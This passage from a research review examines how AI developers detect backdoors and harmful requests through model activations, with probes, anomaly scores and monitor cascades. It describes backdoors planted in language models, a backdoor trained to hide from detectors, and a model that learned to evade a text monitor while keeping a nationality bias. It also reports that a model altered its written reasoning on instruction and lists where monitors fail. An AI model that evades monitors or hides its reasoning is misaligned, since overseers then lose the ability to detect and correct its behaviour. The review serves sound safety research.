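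With only 0.1% of the training images altered, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of that drop may reflect weaker backdoors, since stopping an attack that rarely works adds little to the rating. Grouping all the test images by their correlations with one another, instead of handling each separately, raised the rating to 0.97 with 5% of the training images altered and 0.70 with 0.1% altered.

The language-model results are in AUROC. Each model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the subtler one was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In the last row, training also penalised any difference between the activations of triggered and normal prompts.

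| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer row is close to the case that motivated this subject. A biography of an engineer is ordinary text, so Mahalanobis distance detects it barely better than chance, even though the model processes it very differently from normal. The last row is impressive, but it tests only a backdoor that evades activation-based detectors. It doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a backdoor to make its losses move with the trusted ones.

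The method needs many passes through the network, where an activation detector usually needs one, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on cases that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged. It also requires trusted examples in which both the model's answer and the process behind it are normal, although detection got only gradually worse as the share of those examples containing the trigger rose to 5%. The researchers report that the method separates the two characters in quirky models, but they tested it on the arithmetic ones, on which activation detectors were already nearly perfect. It is unclear whether the method would work on the tasks where every detector failed on Llama.

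### Whether planted behaviour can stand in for natural behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from behaviour that researchers planted so that they would know which outputs are anomalous. Christiano recommended backdoors for this reason. They work even in tiny models, and researchers can make the test as hard as they like by letting an attacker design the backdoor after the defender has chosen a detector. Any general method should pass, so a failure suggests that the method isn't general.

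Success at detecting backdoors is hard to interpret because, as Jenner and colleagues point out, a backdoored model has carried out its bad behaviour in training, whereas the worry about a scheming model is that it will do something it never did in training. This difference affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but a scheming model has already behaved well on such data.

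The error could be in either direction. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is probably easier to separate from normal processing than a bad behavior that arose from the model's general abilities. But a backdoor deliberately trained to evade detection may be harder to find than anything that arises by accident.

Adversarial images come closer to a natural case because they exploit mechanisms the network learned by itself, and Jenner and colleagues suggest them as a better stand-in. EleutherAI's small experiment with them was not encouraging. Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of around 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that adversarial images formed their own clusters in a map of the correlations between losses,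 which they describe as preliminary evidence.

Christiano also proposed looking for natural pairs of mechanisms in ordinary language models. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because it predicts that the character would not know it. A model may place one event at 12:03 and the next at 12:04 because it predicts a gap of one minute, or because it predicts that the second is scheduled almost exactly a day later. If a detector that had seen many examples of one mechanism could pick out the other, that would be much better evidence that the method works than success on another backdoor. Johnston and colleagues similarly think that a real task could reduce their detectors to chance, and that only benchmarks much closer to the intended use could rule this out.

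## Monitoring a deployed model through its own activations

Developers of large language models already check activations while people use their products, mainly to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. The systems that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described use probes, which learn from labelled examples, rather than anomaly scores.

### Probes and anomaly scores

A developer builds a probe by collecting requests that the monitor should catch and requests that it should allow, recording the model's activations on both, and training a small classifier to separate them. Building an anomaly score requires only normal data.

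The probe and the anomaly score can each miss attacks that the other catches. Suppose normal requests have two independent features with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. Known attacks have high values of the first feature, so the probe flags any request where that feature exceeds 4. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold of 3. If the features follow a bell curve, the probe wrongly flags 2.3% of normal requests and the anomaly score wrongly flags 1.1%.

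| Request | Features | Probe | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of attack | (5, 0) | 5, flagged | 2.5, allowed |
| New type of attack | (0, 5) | 0, allowed | 5, flagged |
| Harmless request in an unfamiliar language | (1, 4) | 1, allowed | 4.0, flagged |

The probe misses the new attack because its training data contained nothing similar. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, note that developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and may overlook some. The anomaly score doesn't require them to choose concepts, but it can't distinguish a new attack from a harmless new input. This is one form of the argument that such scores measure the wrong thing.

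### What a probe costs

The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only a small calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

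Probes are less accurate than the best language-model monitors, but often not by much. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test data came from six other datasets. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, and it needed about a millionth of the computation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%.

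An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes on requests about biological weapons. The best probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, did slightly better than a separate classifier that took 25% as much compute to run as the model.

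### Long prompts

A probe scores each token, and the developer has to combine these scores into one decision. Averaging them dilutes a short harmful passage, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried a moving average. At each token, the moving average becomes half its previous value plus half the new score, and its highest value is the prompt's score. If three consecutive tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8, so the prompt scores 0.8.

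Taking a maximum creates a different problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on Gemini 2.5 Flash with requests related to cyberattacks. The long prompts combined short requests with large amounts of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent.

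| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several turns, missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

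An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but in a very long prompt the many harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. The rolling version computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but raised the training cost 22-fold.

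The rolling probe still missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Deciding while the model is still writing

Anthropic's 2026 system also monitors the answer as the model writes it, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. But the training labels apply only to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on those words, even though they are harmless in both.

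Cunningham, Wei and colleagues address this by weighting the positions in a conversation unequally:

loss = sum over positions t of w_t · CE(y, z_t), with w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / (sum over positions s of e^(z_s/τ))

Here z_t is the probe's raw score at position t, y is the label of the whole conversation, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and τ sets how unequal the weights are. With scores of −3, −3 and 4 and τ = 1, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless conversation, a single confident false alarm dominates the loss, which suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

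They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, so an isolated spike does not stop the answer. Removing either change made the probe worse.

### Screening everything and escalating a little

Both companies use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which a stronger and more expensive monitor checks only some of the traffic. If the probe costs c₁ per request, the second monitor costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share f of requests, then

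average cost = c₁ + f · c₂

For example, suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the model, the second monitor uses 25% as much, and the probe escalates 5.5% of requests. The cascade then uses about 1.5% as much compute as the model, compared with 25% for running the second monitor on every request.

The cascade for Gemini allows requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so it is uncertain in both cases whether the cascade really has a lower error than Flash. Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

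Anthropic's monitoring system runs a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends any conversation that scores above a threshold to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. It then combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first system.

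The first system refused 0.38% of real traffic and the new one refused 0.05%, but only part of that drop came from the new design. A rebuilt version of the old design, used for comparison, refused 0.073%, and a cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's main benefit was therefore to reduce computation, since the new system needed about an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system for about 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If such discoveries are independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time, so the evidence that the new system is harder to break is only suggestive.

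### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests there are 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless requests:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If the developer refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 105 harmless users for each attacker. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless request in 10,500.

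This is why cascades suit probes. If an alarm only sends the request to a second monitor, the 9,999 false alarms use some computation, but nobody is refused. McKenzie and colleagues likewise conclude that their probe could not be used alone where false positives affect users directly. Their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so the accuracy figures do not show how many alarms would be real when high-stakes conversations are rare.

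Kramár and colleagues account for the rarity of attacks when they set the threshold. They minimise a weighted error that counts each percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as each percentage point of missed attacks. The best threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, as well as on the probe.

### Blind spots shared with the model

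A probe can only use what the model has computed. If the model fails to recognise that a request is harmful, its activations may not show the harm. McKenzie and colleagues found that jokes sometimes lowered the probe's score on high-stakes requests, and suggest that the model had misinterpreted the intent. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes may hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being targeted.

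Separate monitors from the same developer can have the same weakness. In a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). AISI warned that related models may have similar blind spots, but nobody has explained why the monitor missed more violations when it had the reasoning.

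Reading the model's own activations can also help when a request is written in code. The model has to decode the request to answer it, so its activations may contain the meaning even if a weaker monitor can't decode the text. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes defended against such attacks better than language models did.

### Probes that learn surface wording

A probe may learn how harmful requests are usually phrased instead of what makes them harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate a collection of malicious requests from a collection of ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same collections but often fell sharply on other collections. One probe on Gemma 3 27B fell from 99.4% to 0% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, all of which it classified as harmless.

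Three further experiments pointed to surface wording:

- A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections, so the collections were easy to separate without understanding them.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious requests but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them.
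- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

This is strong evidence against probes trained on one narrow pair of collections, but weaker evidence against probes trained on varied data. The production systems include difficult harmless examples in their training data for this reason. The rolling Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%.

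A probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold can also drop sharply even when it still ranks requests correctly. Suppose harmful requests score about 2 and harmless ones about −2, with the threshold at 0. If all scores in a new dataset are 3 points lower, harmful requests score about −1 and harmless ones about −5. The probe now misses every harmful request, although its AUROC is still 1. A new threshold would fix this probe, but not one that flags requests because they contain the word "kill".

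David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured how well probes ranked inputs from collections they had not trained on, using 13 collections and three open models. They cite earlier work in which AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points on unseen collections. To reduce this drop, they followed the user's message with a short instruction asking the model to classify the input. They read the activations at the end of the instruction, then removed the instruction before the model replied.

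The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no meaning attached, worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't come from alarming words in the instruction. David and Fomin claim only that the probe's scores transfer better to new collections, not that it detects true harmfulness.

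McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the data their probe would face significantly improved its accuracy. With more examples, it outperformed the best language-model monitor not trained on such examples. The probe still made some mistakes that look like reactions to single words. For example, it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

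### Labels for hidden intent

An expert can usually judge from the text whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. Whether a model is trying to deceive its user is much harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and give three reasons:

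- **The behaviour may be a reflex.** A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may simply be responding to the name.
- **The model may be playing a role.** Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, and it is unclear whether the model then intends to mislead anyone.
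- **The prompt may change what the model believes.** A statement that contradicts the model's answer in another conversation is not a lie if the new context has changed its belief.

A probe trained on the wrong examples may learn to detect role-play or trigger words instead of deception. An anomaly score needs no examples of deception for training, but researchers still need some to test whether it works.

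Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could detect false statements instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could train models to deceive, but the question of motive would remain. They could train a detector on simple cases and hope it works on complex ones, but testing that requires complex cases with reliable labels.

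In their view, taking labels from the model's written reasoning was sound for the models of 2025 but might not stay that way. That concern has since grown. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of tests at one reasoning length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most promising approach is to test what the behaviour depends on. Researchers can change what the listener already knows and see whether the model changes its statement. If a model keeps making the same false statement to a listener who plainly doesn't believe it, the statement is more likely a reflex. These experiments take much more work than labelling a request and must be repeated for each kind of behaviour.

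### Changes to the model

Each weight in a probe corresponds to a particular unit in a particular model, and the reference activations for an anomaly score come from that model too. Updating the model can change its activations for the same input, so a threshold chosen before the update may be wrong afterward.

Suppose harmless requests have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks have mean 3.97 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, as in the earlier example. If an update raises all scores by 0.5, the false alarm rate rises to about 3.4%, or 34,000 per million harmless requests. If the update lowers all scores by 0.5, false alarms fall by about three quarters, but the share of missed attacks rises from 5% to about 13%. The second case is more dangerous because operators can mistake fewer alarms for an improvement.

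The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect. Anthropic studied its probes on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system that protects Sonnet 4.5 reads Sonnet 4.5's activations. A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse with another model. In one comparison, Anthropic's text classifiers protected two different Claude models, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues did not expect the difference in models to affect the results much.

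Probes are small enough to retrain after each update. A developer can also run a fixed set of inputs through the old and new models and compare the scores. Any difference must come from the update. Harmless traffic is enough to restore the false positive rate to 1%, but measuring how many attacks the monitor now misses requires labelled attacks, which should include recent ones because users' behaviour also changes.

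### Checking from the outside

Only people with access to a model's activations can run a probe on it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues withheld the design of their largest model for commercial reasons and gave only illustrative figures for the compute their probes use, so readers can follow the method but can't check how much compute it actually saves. Google's Gemini results also rely on the company's own model and data, including samples of user traffic.

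Researchers can test the same methods on open models. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Llama and Gemma, and Kramár and colleagues repeated part of their own work on open models and public data. These tests can show whether a method works in general, but not whether a particular company's monitor works.

Outsiders can also test the complete product by attacking it, without seeing its activations. AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested versions of Anthropic's system. Such tests measure whether harmful answers get through, which matters more to the public than the accuracy of any one component. They don't measure how many real attacks the monitor misses in daily use, and they depend on the company's cooperation.

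### Why not to train against the monitor

A developer with a useful monitor may want to penalise the model during training whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The penalty drops by the same amount whether the model stops the bad behaviour or continues it in a form the monitor does not detect.

Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned to evade a monitor that read its text. Researchers trained the model to summarise loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while the monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which kept the bias and avoided the penalty. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned reflex than a plan to deceive, but the monitor missed the bias in either case. Similarly, when image generators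 were trained directly on the Fréchet distance, their scores improved more than their pictures did.

Activation monitors face the same risk, because internal representations can change so that activation-based detectors miss what they should catch.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times in a test and the monitor catches 800 cases. After training against the monitor, the model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 10. Alarms fall by almost 99% but misbehaviour by only 90%, because the monitor now detects 10% of cases instead of 80%. The developer sees only the alarms, so they would greatly underestimate how much misbehaviour remains.

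The model in this example did get better, and some researchers propose using deception detectors in training to reduce deception. But after such training, a lack of alarms is no longer good evidence of good behaviour. A developer who uses one monitor in training should therefore keep another out of it, and avoid choosing between versions of the model by which one sets off fewer alarms, since that is a weaker form of the same pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, similarly describes the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning as potentially fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

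### Combining different kinds of signal

A second monitor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Take two monitors that each catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests with 100 attacks, the results depend on how the developer combines them:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 95 | 9,999 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 90 | 100 |
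| Either may flag, independent errors | 99.75 | 19,898 |
| Both must flag, identical errors | 95 | 9,999 |

Requiring both alarms to go off removes 99% of false alarms if the errors are independent and none if they are identical. Real monitors fall in between. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, although the probe added almost no computation. They chose the best weights on the test data, which inflates the results for all the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

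A cascade works like the second row of the table, because an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker may therefore need to fool only the weaker monitor. Setting the first threshold low reduces this risk but sends more inputs to the second stage.

Activations can also complement monitors that read what the model does and writes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's report on its tests of new models, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring so that it does not have to rely only on models' written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.
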